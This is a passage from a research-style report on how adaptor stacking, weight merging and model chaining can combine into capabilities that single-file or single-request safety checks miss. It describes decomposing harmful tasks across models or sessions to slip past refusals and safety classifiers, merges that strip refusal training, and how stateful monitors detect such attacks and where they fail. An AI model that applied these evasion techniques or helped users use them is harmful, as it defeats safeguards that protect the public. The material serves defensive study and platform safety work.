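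These experiments do not completely isolate concept fusion, because some of the children left in the data, or in the pictures used for fine-tuning, may have been wearing glasses. A further experiment gives cleaner evidence. It used Stable Diffusion 1.4 and a Pokémon character that first appeared after the model's training. No prompt the researchers tried produced the character. After they fine-tuned the model on 200 pictures of it, 87 of 100 outputs showed it wearing glasses. When they replaced the character's name with a meaningless string of letters, 85 of 100 did. The model learned the character from fine-tuning and combined it with glasses, which it could already draw.

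Creţu and colleagues tested concepts that a model had learned separately. They did not load two adaptors together, so their results do not measure stacking. They also acknowledge that CSAM is more complex than a child wearing glasses, and that they cannot confirm their results carry over to it.

The study still matters for screening single files. A detector for CSAM-specialised adaptors would correctly pass an adaptor trained on ordinary pictures of children, yet that adaptor can restore an ability that the base model's developer tried to remove. A harmful combination may therefore need only one adaptor, because the base model is the other component.

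### Direct tests of stacking

Direct measurements of stacked adaptors come from research on making better images, and they use harmless subjects. Zhong and colleagues collected 22 public adaptors for characters, clothing, styles, backgrounds and objects, and combined them into 480 sets of two to five. Each set included a character adaptor and had no two adaptors of the same kind, which made conflicts less likely.

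The researchers used GPT-4V, an AI model that can interpret images, to score the results out of 10. The average score fell from above 8.5 with two adaptors to about 6 with five. The ordinary weighted sum scored only 0.04 points below LoRA Switch with two adaptors, but 1.32 points below it with five.

Scores fell more steeply when the researchers used a faster version of the model, which draws an image in eight or nine steps instead of 100 or 200. These are the scores for how well the images combined the required elements:

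| Adaptors loaded | Weighted sum | LoRA Switch | LoRA Composite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 7.52 | 8.08 | 8.13 |
| Three | 5.16 | 6.39 | 6.07 |
| Four | 3.49 | 5.08 | 4.53 |

GPT-4V's composition scores are a rough measure, since they had a correlation of only 0.45 with human ratings and changed with the order of the images. Two human raters did agree that the weighted sum was the weakest method, giving it 3.14 out of 5 for composition, compared with 3.91 for LoRA Switch and 3.78 for LoRA Composite.

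### Why adaptors interfere

Interference is the loss of quality or accuracy when adaptors affect each other's results. Meral and colleagues attribute much of it to overlapping attention. When they asked for a particular cat and a particular plush penguin, the standard method produced two cats because the attention meant for each had blended. When asked for a book and a cup, existing methods produced a cup decorated with the book's cover.

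Adaptors for different kinds of things, such as a cat and a jacket, should interfere less than adaptors for two animals, because a cat and a jacket have different roles in the picture, while two animals compete to be the subject of the same region. Zhong and colleagues did not test this directly, since they left same-kind pairs out of their main experiment.

Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *SDO*, look for the cause in the weights. Every adaptor on a model changes the same layers, and two adaptors may push a layer's output along similar directions. The rank-1 adaptor in the example added (−0.5, 0, −1), which lies along the direction (1, 0, 2). If another adaptor adds (1, 0, 2) to the same input, the two together add (0.5, 0, 1), the opposite of the first adaptor's change. The adaptor that added (0, 2, 0) did not interfere in this way because its direction is at right angles to the first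 adaptor's.

Wang and colleagues measure the overlap between adaptors i and j in a layer as

**ρᵢⱼ = ‖UᵢᵀUⱼ‖²**

The columns of U are an adaptor's strongest output directions, and the squared double bars mean the sum of the squared entries. With one direction per adaptor, the score is 0 if the directions are at right angles and 1 if they lie along the same line. The leading-direction fingerprint, u₁, is the first column of U, so a platform that stores fingerprints already has part of what it needs to calculate this score.

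The researchers present overlap as a partial cause of interference. In support, they report that reducing overlap made characters more recognisable and scenes more stable, with the largest gains when there were four or five characters. Their method rewrites the adaptors before the model uses them, so a platform that records approved files would have no record of the weights that produced the image.

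### Methods that reduce interference

Researchers have made stacking adaptors more reliable since 2024. In a study presented at the computer-vision conference ICCV in 2025, 50 people rated how faithfully images showed both subjects. Meral and colleagues' method scored 3.32 out of 5, compared with 2.0 for the weighted sum.

*LoRACLR* (Simsar, Hofmann and colleagues, 2024; published at the CVPR conference in 2025) combined 12 adaptors that each depicted a different person, and used a face-recognition model to measure how well each likeness survived. With ordinary adaptors and simple averaging, the score fell from 0.683 to 0.098. With the paper's method, which adjusts a new set of weights to reproduce what each adaptor does alone, it rose slightly, from 0.799 to 0.828.

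Simple averaging only slightly lowered the score of a specialised type of adaptor, from 0.728 to 0.706. How badly adaptors interfere with each other therefore depends on their training as well as their number. LoRACLR merges adaptors into a single model instead of stacking them, but the experiment shows that a dozen adaptors can share one model without losing their subjects.

Some claims of progress rest on weaker measurements. *LoRAtorio* (2025) reports that its CLIPScore, which measures how well an image matches its prompt, does not fall as more adaptors are loaded. But Zhong and colleagues found almost no correlation between CLIPScore and human ratings of composition. *Training-Free Multi-Concept LoRA Composition with Prompt-Aware Weighting* (Tsoumplekas, Bounareli and Argyriou, 2026) also points out that an image can match its prompt well and still lose the likeness of a specific person.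 Its method sets each adaptor's strength according to how much the adaptor's trigger words affect the meaning of the prompt.

Combining many adaptors at once is still difficult. Wang and colleagues compared images with two to five characters and found that the weighted sum and earlier methods mixed up identities more as the number of characters grew.

### Systems that choose the adaptors

Users don't need to know which adaptors to combine, because software can choose them. *Stylus* (Luo, Wong and colleagues, 2024), an early system, selects from about 75,000 adaptors. An AI model first writes a better description of each adaptor from its sample images and its maker's notes. When a user enters a prompt, the system finds the 150 closest descriptions. A language model then divides the prompt into parts and assigns suitable adaptors to each. Human raters preferred the resulting images to those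 from Stable Diffusion models without added adaptors by about two to one.

When the researchers chose adaptors by similarity alone, loading the three whose descriptions were closest to the prompt, the images matched their prompts less well than the base model's images did. Sometimes one adaptor suppressed the rest of the scene. For example, an adaptor for fancy cakes erased the man meant to be eating one. Stylus reduces this problem by limiting how many adaptors it loads and lowering their strengths, but does not eliminate it.

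In *AutoLoRA*, Li, Duan and colleagues (2025) removed the need for descriptions when selecting adaptors. They trained an encoder that takes an adaptor's weights and places the adaptor near text describing what it draws. They tested the system on 162 popular Flux adaptors, loading up to three per prompt. The system recalculates each adaptor's strength in each layer and at each step of drawing, rather than using a fixed number chosen by the user, so a list of the files with one strength for each would not be enough to reproduce the model.

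Automatic selection makes it more likely that adaptors will be combined in ways that no person has considered. A user could receive the output of a pair without knowing that either adaptor exists. But the operator controls which adaptors are in the collection. Luo and colleagues, for example, left out those that Civitai had labelled as adult content. The operator could also set rules for which adaptors can be combined, because its system selects them.

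### How far interference limits the risk

Interference between adaptors offers some protection. Someone who needs five adaptors for one picture will get many failures, and two adaptors for similar subjects may blend those subjects into one. In language models, *When Does LoRA Reuse Work?* (Chen et al., 2026) found that reusing adaptors relies more on shallow pattern matching than on logically integrating what they contain. If the same holds for dangerous subjects, a model loaded with two adaptors that each contain part of the relevant knowledge may not be able to reason with both parts. An image model has an easier task, since it only has to show two things in one picture.

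Some of the measured interference may also come from faulty files. In *Audit Before You Merge*, Aharon, Glazer and Aharon studied public adaptors for a language model and found that some were made for a different version of the base model and others changed almost nothing. Including such files raised measured interference by about 10 percentage points. A user who chose compatible files would encounter less interference.

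The protection is much weaker when two components are enough. Zhong and colleagues' pairs scored above 8.5 out of 10, and the simplest method was nearly as good as the alternative. The scores also depended on how accurately an image reproduced a particular character or garment, but an image could get such details wrong and still be harmful.

Failures also matter little, because the user can try again. By Creţu and colleagues' formula, a combination that works one time in five has a 95 percent chance of succeeding at least once in 14 attempts. If it works one time in 20, reaching that chance takes 59 attempts. A graphics processor generates an image in seconds, so even a high failure rate may cause only a short delay.

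The evidence suggests that interference is a weak barrier to combining two components of different kinds. It comes from harmless subjects, however, and no published study appears to have directly measured how much stacking raises a harmful capability. A platform that cannot test every combination would do better to start with complementary pairs than with large stacks.

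## Merged weights

A user who saves the combined weights of a stack creates a merge, an ordinary checkpoint that people can share and modify again. People also merge whole checkpoints without adaptors. *Evolutionary Optimization of Model Merging Recipes* (Akiba, Shing and colleagues, 2024) reports that, for some time, the most popular Stable Diffusion models were merges made by enthusiasts rather than the original models or fine-tuned versions of them.

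### Averaging and task arithmetic

The simplest way to merge two models is to average their weights. If θ₁ and θ₂ are the full lists of weights, the merged model is

**θ = λθ₁ + (1 − λ)θ₂**

where λ, a number between 0 and 1, sets the first model's share. A common variant, SLERP (spherical linear interpolation), follows an arc between the two sets of weights instead of a straight line.

Task arithmetic combines the changes that fine-tuning made. A task vector τ is the difference between a fine-tuned model's weights and those of its base model, θ₀. The maker of the merge multiplies each task vector by a chosen strength and adds the results to the base:

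**θ = θ₀ + λ₁τ₁ + λ₂τ₂ + …**

An adaptor's matrix product BA is its task vector for one layer, so adding task vectors gives the same sum as ordinary stacking, except that the maker saves the result.

Here is a case with only two weights:

```
Base model:   (1, 1)
Model A:      (3, 1)    task vector A = (3, 1) - (1, 1) = (2, 0)
Model B:      (1, 2)    task vector B = (1, 2) - (1, 1) = (0, 1)

Half strength each:  (1, 1) + 0.5 × (2, 0) + 0.5 × (0, 1) = (2, 1.5)
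Full strength each:  (1, 1) + (2, 0) + (0, 1)             = (3, 2)
```

The half-strength merge is also the plain average of A and B, so it keeps only half of what each model learned. The full-strength merge keeps both changes in full and produces (3, 2), which no average of A and B could produce.

### TIES and DARE

Task vectors can cancel each other where two models changed the same weight in opposite directions. TIES, a refinement of task arithmetic, reduces this in three steps:

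1. Keep the largest changes in each task vector and set the rest to zero.
2. For each weight, add up the remaining changes to decide whether the merged change will be positive or negative.
3. Average the changes that have the chosen sign and ignore the others.

Suppose A and B had also changed a third weight, A by +3 and B by −1. Task arithmetic at half strength would add 1.5 − 0.5 = 1 to that weight. TIES at half strength would use the positive sign, ignore B's change and add half of A's, which is 1.5.

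DARE thins the task vectors before merging. It sets a randomly chosen share p of the entries to zero and divides the others by 1 − p. If p is 0.5, the 2 in task vector A becomes either 0 or 4, so its average value is still 2. The thinned vectors interfere with each other less, and the maker then combines them by task arithmetic or TIES.

### Why merged models usually share a base

These methods work best on models fine-tuned from the same base. Song and Zheng (2026) explain in *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* that a network's internal units have no natural order. A layer with n units has n! orderings (n × (n − 1) × … × 1) that all give the same outputs. Two networks trained from scratch will almost certainly have different orderings, so averaging their weights mixes unrelated units. Models fine-tuned from the same base start with the same ordering and largely keep it.

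A shared base also keeps the models close together. Song and Zheng give a bound on the loss, a measure of a model's error, after an equal average:

**loss of the merge ≤ average loss of the two models + (L/8) × ‖θ₁ − θ₂‖²**

L is a limit on how sharply the loss can curve, and the last term is the squared distance between the models. For A and B, the squared distance is 2² + 1² = 5. The closer the two models are, the less a merge can fall short of their average. But that average may combine a strong model's score on a task with a weak one's, so the bound does not guarantee that a merge keeps either model's skill.

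### Merges that outperform their sources

A merged model can also perform much better than any of the models it was made from. Akiba and colleagues merged a Japanese language model with two English models that specialise in mathematics, all derived from the same base model. They tested the merged model on 250 mathematics problems in Japanese, and counted an answer as correct only if the number was right and the reasoning was in Japanese.

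| Model | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Base model | 2.0% |
| Japanese model | 9.6% |
| First mathematics model | 18.4% |
| Second mathematics model | 30.0% |
| TIES merge, standard settings | 4.4% |
| DARE and TIES merge, standard settings | 35.2% |
| DARE and TIES merge, optimised settings | 52.0% |

The researchers optimised the settings with 1,000 automated trials on a separate set of 1,069 problems. The best strengths added up to nearly 2, so this merge was closer to adding the full changes than to averaging them. When they instead fine-tuned the source models on the same problems, the best result was 43.2 percent.

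The merging method strongly affects the merged model's performance, and the best method varies. *A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that task arithmetic merges of four or more models reliably beat the best source model in three of four model families, while TIES merges performed close to the base model. *LoRA Soups* (2024) found that merging a mathematics adaptor with a coding adaptor produced a model that could solve problems requiring both skills.

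All these skills are harmless, but the experiments show that a platform cannot predict a merged model's abilities from the separate scores of its source models. The same three models produced one merge that was worse than any of them and another that was far better.

### How merging removes a component's history

To merge an adaptor into a checkpoint, a program calculates W + BA for each layer and saves only the result. In the earlier rank-1 example, the new file would hold the nine numbers of the sum but not the six in B and A. Those nine numbers don't show what the adaptor contributed. The adaptor's description, trigger word and training record stay with its original file unless the maker copies them, and the new checkpoint's hash matches neither source. The detectors described earlier take an adaptor as input, so screening a merged checkpoint requires a different procedure.

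Anyone who has the exact base model can subtract it from the merged weights to find the total change. If the maker merged only one adaptor, this recovers BA, apart from the adaptor's strength setting and rounding errors. If the maker merged several components, it recovers only their sum, which many other sets of components could also have produced. In the two-weight example, merging models A and B at half strength gives a total change of (1, 0.5), but a single fine-tuned model with the task vector (1, 0.5) would give the same change.

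A platform therefore depends on makers to declare which models they merged, and one undeclared merge also hides part of the ancestry of every later model built from it.

The same loss of separation can protect a safety measure. *AlignGuard* (2024) describes adaptors that suppress unsafe content in image models. It recommends merging them into the weights before release, because the change is then difficult to reverse.

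### Merging can weaken refusals

*Model Merging and Safety Alignment* (Hammoud, Michieli and colleagues, 2024) was the first study of how merging affects safety training. It used five language models of 7 or 8 billion weights. Two of them, Mistral and Llama 3, were general-purpose instruct models, which their developers had trained to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. The other three were specialists: OpenBioLLM in biomedicine, MAmmoTH in science and mathematics, and WizardMath in mathematics.

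The researchers merged these models with TIES, DARE combined with TIES, SLERP and a form of weighted averaging. They chose the strengths either by trying many settings or with automated methods that used sample questions. They then gave each model 1,733 unsafe prompts, and an automated judge decided whether each answer was safe. This table shows the percentage of safe answers:

| Source models | Merges made without safety data | Merges made with safety data |
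|---|---|---|
| Mistral 91.5, MAmmoTH 64.8 | 60.6 to 75.1 | 74.4 to 78.3 |
| Llama 3 97.9, OpenBioLLM 48.3 | 79.8 to 92.6 | 90.7 to 96.1 |
| Mistral 91.6, WizardMath 80.0, MAmmoTH 65.0 | 48.3 to 76.5 | 65.3 to 81.1 |

Every merge was less safe than its safest source, but by widely varying amounts. All the Llama 3 merges scored above 73.1, the midpoint of their two sources. In the other two groups, some merges scored below the least safe source. The lowest score in each row came from an automated search that chose the strengths based on specialist knowledge alone, without regard to whether they preserved refusals.

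For the last column, the researchers added unsafe questions paired with refusals to the data they used to choose the strengths. This raised the Llama 3 TIES merge from 79.8 to 96.0 and slightly improved its score on biomedical questions. The method needs at least one source that refuses reliably, and the Mistral merges stayed well below Mistral's own score.

The source models that lowered the scores were specialized in ordinary subjects, so a search for harmful training data would have given no reason to flag them. The study did not cover components designed to pass checks individually.

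### Merging can also restore refusals

Later researchers used merging to repair safety training. *Combining Domain and Alignment Vectors Provides Better Knowledge-Safety Trade-offs in LLMs* (Thakkar, Fournier and colleagues, 2025) describes a method called MergeAlign. It adds two task vectors at full strength to a pre-trained base model, which has not yet had instruction or safety training. One vector comes from a specialist model and the other from the base model's instruct version.

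Thakkar and colleagues tested the method on Llama 3 models that specialise in medicine and finance. The medical model gave safe answers to 67.8 percent of prompts in one safety test and 29.7 percent in another. Merging raised those figures to 99.7 and 98.3 percent and barely changed the average score on medical questions, which went from 61.4 to 61.3. The results for finance were similar.

These results seem to conflict with those of Hammoud and colleagues, who also merged a medical specialist with the instruct version of Llama 3. A likely part of the explanation is the starting point. In the two-weight example, let A be the specialist and B the instruct model, so that the safety training is the +1 in B's task vector:

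```
Start from the base and add both changes in full:
  (1, 1) + (2, 0) + (0, 1)           = (3, 2)      safety change: all of it

Start from B and add half of the difference between A and B:
  A - B = (3, 1) - (1, 2)            = (2, -1)
  (1, 2) + 0.5 × (2, -1)             = (2, 1.5)    safety change: half of it
```

MergeAlign uses the first calculation. Hammoud and colleagues used the second, measuring the specialist's task vector from the instruct model. If the specialist descends from the pre-trained base and never had the safety training, this task vector includes the safety training with a coefficient of −1, which undoes it. The two studies also used different specialists and judges, so the starting point may not explain the whole difference. However, Thakkar and colleagues found that strengths below 1 gave worse results, and that SLERP, which interpolates between the two models,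 was less safe than MergeAlign.

MergeAlign made a coding model from the Qwen 2.5 family safer with little loss of skill, but it made a mathematics model from the same family less safe and worse at mathematics. The researchers suggest that mathematical reasoning is especially sensitive to changes in the weights.

When later fine-tuning has weakened an instruct model's refusals, a simpler repair is to average the fine-tuned weights with the original ones. *Safeguard Fine-Tuned LLMs Through Pre- and Post-Tuning Model Merging* (Farn, Su and colleagues, 2024) tested this on three model families and four kinds of task. Averaging often brought the rate of harmful answers close to the original instruct model's, while maintaining or improving task performance.

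*SafeMERGE* (Djuhera, Kadhe and colleagues, 2025) changes only the layers that seem to need repair. For each layer, it subtracts the pre-trained model's weights from the instruct model's to estimate what safety training changed. It then measures how closely the fine-tuned adaptor's change follows the same directions. If the match falls below a threshold, it blends the adaptor's layer with the same layer of another adaptor trained to refuse harmful requests.

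Djuhera and colleagues compared SafeMERGE with the approach of Farn and colleagues on models fine-tuned for school mathematics. The table shows the percentage of harmful answers in one safety test:

| Instruct model | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning | Merged with the instruct model | SafeMERGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 5.0 | 27.8 | 9.5 | 7.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11.3 | 28.3 | 13.5 | 8.8 |
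| Qwen 2 7B | 18.2 | 25.3 | 17.4 | 8.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 14.2 | 22.1 | 17.7 | 10.1 |

SafeMERGE kept each model's mathematics score within half a point of the fine-tuned model's, or raised it. Merging with the whole instruct model lowered scores more, with Qwen 2.5 falling from 77.0 to 65.7. Weight arithmetic can remove a trained behaviour as well as add one. For example, an older repair method in the same comparison subtracts the task vector of an unsafe model.

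Merging can also preserve safety training in models that learn a new language. *BYOL* (2026) reports that specialised models for Chichewa and Māori had worse bias and toxicity scores than Google's Gemma 3 instruct model, and that merging them with that model brought their scores close to the original's.

A platform therefore should not treat the word "merge" in a description as a warning sign in itself. The repairs hardly changed general knowledge scores in the tests by Djuhera and colleagues, which fits their view that safety training mainly governs refusals. A repaired model may therefore refuse a dangerous question but still contain the information needed to answer it.

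### Which behaviour survives a merge

The size of each task vector helps determine which behaviour a merge keeps. In *Asymmetric Collapse in Model Merging*, Choudhary, Fonseca and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned two copies of a small Gemma 3 model, one to sort medical prompts into four levels of harm and the other to refuse harmful prompts. The researchers merged the copies with equal weights, using four standard methods.

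The refusing model declined 88 percent of adversarial prompts before merging, and the merged models still declined 81 to 85 percent. But accuracy at judging levels of harm fell from 77 percent to between 0.6 and 12.9 percent.

The two task vectors were almost at right angles, so they did not cancel each other. But the refusal training had changed each layer four to five times as much as the other training. TIES merges, which favour large changes, used the refusal vector's sign for 73.5 percent of the weights where the two vectors had opposite signs.

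To test this explanation, the researchers retrained the refusing model on far fewer examples, which made its largest changes much rarer. The merge that used DARE with TIES then declined only 29 percent of adversarial prompts, while its accuracy on levels of harm rose to 20 percent. The other three methods still lost almost all of that ability, so size does not fully explain the result. The study covers only one small model and one pair of skills, but it suggests that a harmful trait could dominate a merge if its task vector is large and vanish if it is small.

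### The safety-floor argument

A pre-trained base model has had no safety training, so merging an instruct model back towards its base should weaken its safeguards. In *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off*, Hu, Minixhofer and Collier (2025) made such merges to reduce instruct models' tendency to be overconfident. The merges did reduce it, and sometimes improved accuracy.

They also tested the safety of merges at nine strengths in two model families. The hazardous-knowledge test measures how accurately a model answers questions on dangerous subjects, so a lower score is safer. On the toxicity test, a higher score is safer.

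| Model | Hazardous knowledge | Toxicity test |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B, base | 56.2 | 43.2 |
| Gemma 3 12B, merges | 57.2 to 58.8 | 43.2 to 58.2 |
| Gemma 3 12B, instruct | 56.4 | 86.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, base | 60.8 | 60.3 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, merges | 60.7 to 62.5 | 57.8 to 59.3 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, instruct | 58.4 | 82.8 |

Hazardous knowledge barely changed, but even the merges closest to the instruct models lost much of those models' advantage on toxicity. Hu and colleagues argue that this adds no new risk to the public. They reason that the base model sets a "Safety Floor" because anyone can already download it, and that any merge between it and its instruct version is at least as safe as the base alone.

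The first part of the argument is sound where the base is public, because someone who wants a model without safety training can use the base instead of a merge. The second part does not follow, and the measurements do not quite support it. Every Gemma merge scored higher on hazardous knowledge than both of its sources, by up to 2.4 points over the higher one, and every Qwen merge did slightly worse than the base on toxicity. These differences are small and may be noise, since the researchers give no margins of error for the scores, but they could not occur if the base were a strict floor on safety.

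A merge can also be more useful than the base for a harmful purpose even if it contains no more knowledge. Gemma's base model passed 19 percent of an instruction-following test, and its instruct version passed 77 percent. The merge closest to the instruct version passed 76 percent, but its toxicity score had fallen from 86.4 to 58.2, which indicates much weaker safeguards. The added risk may still be small, since fine-tuning can already remove refusals from an instruct model, but that argument does not depend on the base being a floor.

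The argument does not extend to merges of two specialised models. Merging A back towards its base can only give points between (3, 1) and (1, 1), where the second weight is always 1. Merging A with B gives (2, 1.5), which lies on neither model's path back to the base. The Japanese mathematics merge had this form, and it scored 52 percent, while its base scored 2 percent and its best source scored 30 percent. If dangerous skills combined in the same way, neither the base nor the sources would limit what the merge could do. Hu and colleagues did not test this case, so a platform that hosts merges of specialists cannot rely on their flat scores for reassurance.

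### What is missing for image models

Most of this safety evidence measures whether language models refuse requests, and the hazardous-knowledge scores measure what information they contain. Neither shows what a merged image model can depict. A drop in refusals from 98 to 80 percent has no direct equivalent in an image model that generates whatever its weights allow.

The available studies of merged image models use harmless subjects and measure different things. *SSR-Merge* (2026) merged adaptors from a pool of ten subjects for FLUX.1-dev, then used 100 prompts that each requested two to four subjects. With the paper's own method, a detector found every requested subject in 91 percent of the images. Simpler merges could produce the right kinds of object but lost fine detail, so a particular toy bear became a generic one.

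*LILAC* (2026) reports worse results for identity. With three subjects merged, the average identity score was 0.29, just below the study's cutoff of 0.32, although concept fidelity was still high at 0.81. Adding more subjects reduced identity further. This weakness would matter more to someone trying to depict a specific person than to someone who wanted only a general category of content. Even for specific people, it is not a dependable barrier, since Simsar and colleagues merged 12 adaptors of different people and kept their likenesses.

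Merging may also affect the protections developers build into image models. *Safety Alignment Backfires* (2024) examines how suppressed concepts can re-emerge after fine-tuning, and proposes merging a separate safety module into the fine-tuned model to prevent this. Concept unlearning changes the weights, so a merge might weaken it, as merges weakened refusals in language models. *DiffSafeMerge* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) found that a hidden behaviour in a source model vanished in 10 of 14 merges and survived strongly in three. The small image models it tested took no prompts, so the results do not show what a merged text-to-image model could depict.

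The safety-floor argument is weaker still for an image model whose developer filtered a concept out of the training data. The base model may be safer than models that others have fine-tuned from it, and merging it with one of them could restore the concept, much as adaptors did in the experiments by Creţu and colleagues.

A direct test would merge two image models that had each learned one half of a lawful proxy, such as a new character and an unusual object. It would compare how many attempts the merged model and each source model needed to show both in one image. No published study appears to have done this for a restricted category or a close proxy.

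## Chains of models and tools

Unlike merging, chaining changes no weights and gives a platform no new file to inspect. The models exchange only text or images. If m₁ and m₂ are two models, the user computes

**o₁ = m₁(x₁), then o₂ = m₂(x₂, o₁)**

where x₁ and x₂ are the user's requests and o₁ and o₂ are the models' outputs. A harmful result can come from the way the user divides the work, even if neither model would produce it alone.

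Suppose the organisers of a treasure hunt forbid AI tools to reveal the full address of the prize. A player gives a riddle to one tool, which outputs the name of a street. The player then asks a second tool which house on that street has a blue door, and gets the number 14. The player now has the full address, but a filter that checks each output alone would pass both because neither contains all of it. To catch this, the operator of the second tool would have to read the player's request together with the answer.

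### Pairing a capable model with a permissive one

*Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt, 2024) gave the first systematic demonstration of this kind of misuse. It considers a user with access to a very capable model that refuses harmful requests and a weaker model that rarely refuses. The user gives the capable model only the difficult, harmless work and leaves the easy but harmful part to the weaker one. Because the capable model never receives a harmful request, its safeguards never fail.

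The researchers tested four areas: code with a deliberate security flaw, images containing nudity, hacking scripts, and manipulative political messages. This table gives the percentage of successful attempts in the first three:

| Task | Capable model alone | Weaker model alone | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flawed code (Claude 3 Opus, Llama 2 70B) | 0 | 3.3 | 42.7 |
| Flawed code (Claude 3 Opus, Mistral 7B) | 0 | 24.3 | 49.7 |
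| Images, everyday activities (DALL-E 3, Stable Diffusion 1.5) | 0 | 4 | 14 |
| Images, unrealistic settings (same models) | 0 | 2 | 30 |
| Images, unusual poses (same models) | 1 | 12 | 54 |
| Hacking scripts (Claude 3 Opus, Mixtral 8x7B) | 1.5 | 10.8 | 21.5 |

The researchers also gave all the parts of a task to a single model, except for DALL-E 3, which could not edit images. The "alone" columns show the results of whichever approach worked better. The gains therefore depended on using two models with different strengths, not only on dividing the work.

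For the political messages, GPT-4 simulated the targeted users. The pair of models did better than either model alone in every setting. The reported improvement was 5 percent when a message had to influence one user and 33 percent when it had to influence two.

This last result is the weakest because it rests only on one model's predictions of how invented users would react. GPT-4 also judged the code and the scripts, on tasks that another model had written. The researchers labelled the images themselves, without knowing which system had made each one. The scores probably contain some errors, but only very large errors could explain a rise from 3 to 43 percent.

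The weaker model still has to be good enough to finish the task. Llama 2 13B, paired with Claude 3 Opus, succeeded at only 4 percent of the coding tasks. Success rates generally rose as either model improved, so a new release can make an older model more useful for harm.

Open models can fill the weaker role, and they are improving quickly. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) puts advanced open-weight models only several months behind the best proprietary ones. The safeguards on open-weight models are also much easier to remove, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026).

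Instead of building a chain, a user could jailbreak the capable model by wording a request so that the model fails to refuse it. Jones and colleagues did not try hard to do this, and they accept that a good jailbreak might have scored higher on some tasks. But developers can fix jailbreaks by making refusals more robust, which would not stop a chain because its capable model sees only requests it is right to answer.

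### Results with newer models

Newer models often refuse a harmful task when they see all of it but still help with its parts. For *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025) wrote 50 harmful biology questions that well-guarded models refuse and weak models get wrong. GPT-5 answered about 1 percent of them when asked directly. It answered 48 percent of the harmless-looking questions that a weak model derived from them, and the weak model used those answers to get 50.6 percent of the original questions right. The best jailbreak in the comparison got 18.7 percent of them right.

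Without help, the weak model scored close to chance on the multiple-choice questions. That score is a fairer baseline than GPT-5's 1 percent, which was low because GPT-5 refused. Against models that refused less often, ordinary jailbreaks worked about as well as splitting the questions, or slightly better.

*Hidden in Plain Sight* (Kothamasu, Smith and Yadav, 2026) tested seven models as agents, which use software tools to carry out tasks. The 253 tasks, set in a test environment, included data theft and financial crime. Six of the models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, refused 88 to 96 percent of the tasks when given each one whole, and completed at most 2.8 percent. When given the same tasks in parts, with each part in a new conversation, they refused 6 to 17 percent and completed 43 to 68 percent. Three separate safety classifiers each rated about 97 percent of the parts harmless.

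This experiment used one model throughout, so it measures the effect of splitting a task, not of pairing two models. It does suggest why a user might want a capable model, since a small Llama model with its refusals removed attempted every whole task but completed none.

*Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) tested a pair of newer models on difficult cybersecurity exercises. The open model gpt-oss-120b solved none by itself, but solved 37 to 40 percent when it directed copies of the stronger GPT-5.2. The software around the models also differed between the two tests, so the stronger model may not account for the whole gain.

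Attackers have already used this approach outside the laboratory. The same paper describes a case, disclosed by Anthropic in November 2025, in which attackers used Anthropic's coding agent against about thirty targets. They split the operation into small tasks that looked innocent, and Anthropic later identified it by connecting evidence from separate sessions.

### Harmless outputs as training data

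Training on one model's outputs can also make another model permanently more capable. In *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning on Safeguarded Outputs*, Kaunismaa, Griffin and colleagues (2026) trained an open model on harmless-looking answers from a safeguarded one. This closed about 40 percent of the gap in harmful capability between the open model and an unrestricted frontier model.

A check for harmful training data would miss the added capability, because the researchers had filtered harmful examples out of the training set. To find it, a tester would have to measure what the model can do after training.

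### Editing and reference images

An image pipeline can combine a model that draws a picture with an editing model, which changes an existing picture according to an instruction. Some systems also accept a reference image with a subject or style for the model to reproduce.

These stages can supply content that no adaptor provides. Each of the deepfake models that Hawkins and colleagues counted required someone to collect pictures of a person and train on them. A user who supplies a photograph as a reference image may be able to depict the person in it without any training, even a private person for whom no adaptor exists. The likeness comes from the photograph, so inspecting the model files would not reveal it.

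Jones and colleagues tested image editing directly by having the weaker model edit pictures from the more capable one. They did not include reference images, so their results do not show how much such images add.

An image-editing service can check the uploaded image, the instruction and the result. *UniSAFE* (2026), a safety benchmark, bases its verdict mainly on the finished image and uses the original to identify what changed. This approach suits a chain of models, since a harmless photograph and a vague instruction can still produce a prohibited image. For recognisable people, the finished image may not be enough to judge by, because a lawful portrait and a non-consensual one can look the same. *Editing on the Generative Manifold* (2026) recommends requiring explicit consent for portrait edits that preserve the person's identity.

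People can also try to protect their own photographs with the method in *MIRAGE* (2026), which slightly alters a photograph so that a commercial service's safety filter misclassifies it as prohibited content and the service refuses to edit it. This would not stop someone whose editing software has no such filter.

### Monitoring requests together

The main defence against chains is to judge related requests together instead of one at a time. Researchers call a monitor that does this "stateful" because it keeps a record of earlier requests. Only an operator that receives the requests can run a stateful monitor.

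In their 2025 benchmark, Brown and colleagues measured how much such a record helps. They first gave single requests to Llama Guard 3, a model that classifies text as safe or unsafe. It distinguished parts of harmful questions from parts of permitted ones with an AUROC of only 0.60, compared with 0.71 for jailbreaks. Training it on examples of both raised these figures to 0.76 and 0.89.

The researchers then kept a record for each user. The monitor scored every request, stored up to 30 of the most suspicious, and gave them to a language model to judge as a group. Because the monitor chose requests by suspicion instead of date, an early warning sign stayed in the record however many requests followed.

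| Model judging the requests | AUROC, single requests | AUROC, record for each user |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B, with extra training | 0.76 | 0.79 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.71 | 0.86 |

The larger model gained much more, probably because it was better at connecting separate pieces of evidence. Both models raised many more false alarms when harmful requests made up a small share of a user's activity. The design also assumes that the operator can trace all of a person's requests to one account.

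A monitor also has to raise the alarm at the right time. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) tested 17 monitor set-ups on about 6,200 synthetic agent transcripts. The better ones separated harmful split tasks from harmless ones with an AUROC of about 0.95. But monitors that judged the agent's actions raised their first alarm between its first harmful step and the completion of the task in only 33 to 50 percent of harmful cases. Most of the mistimed alarms came too early, often at preparatory steps that caused no harm themselves.

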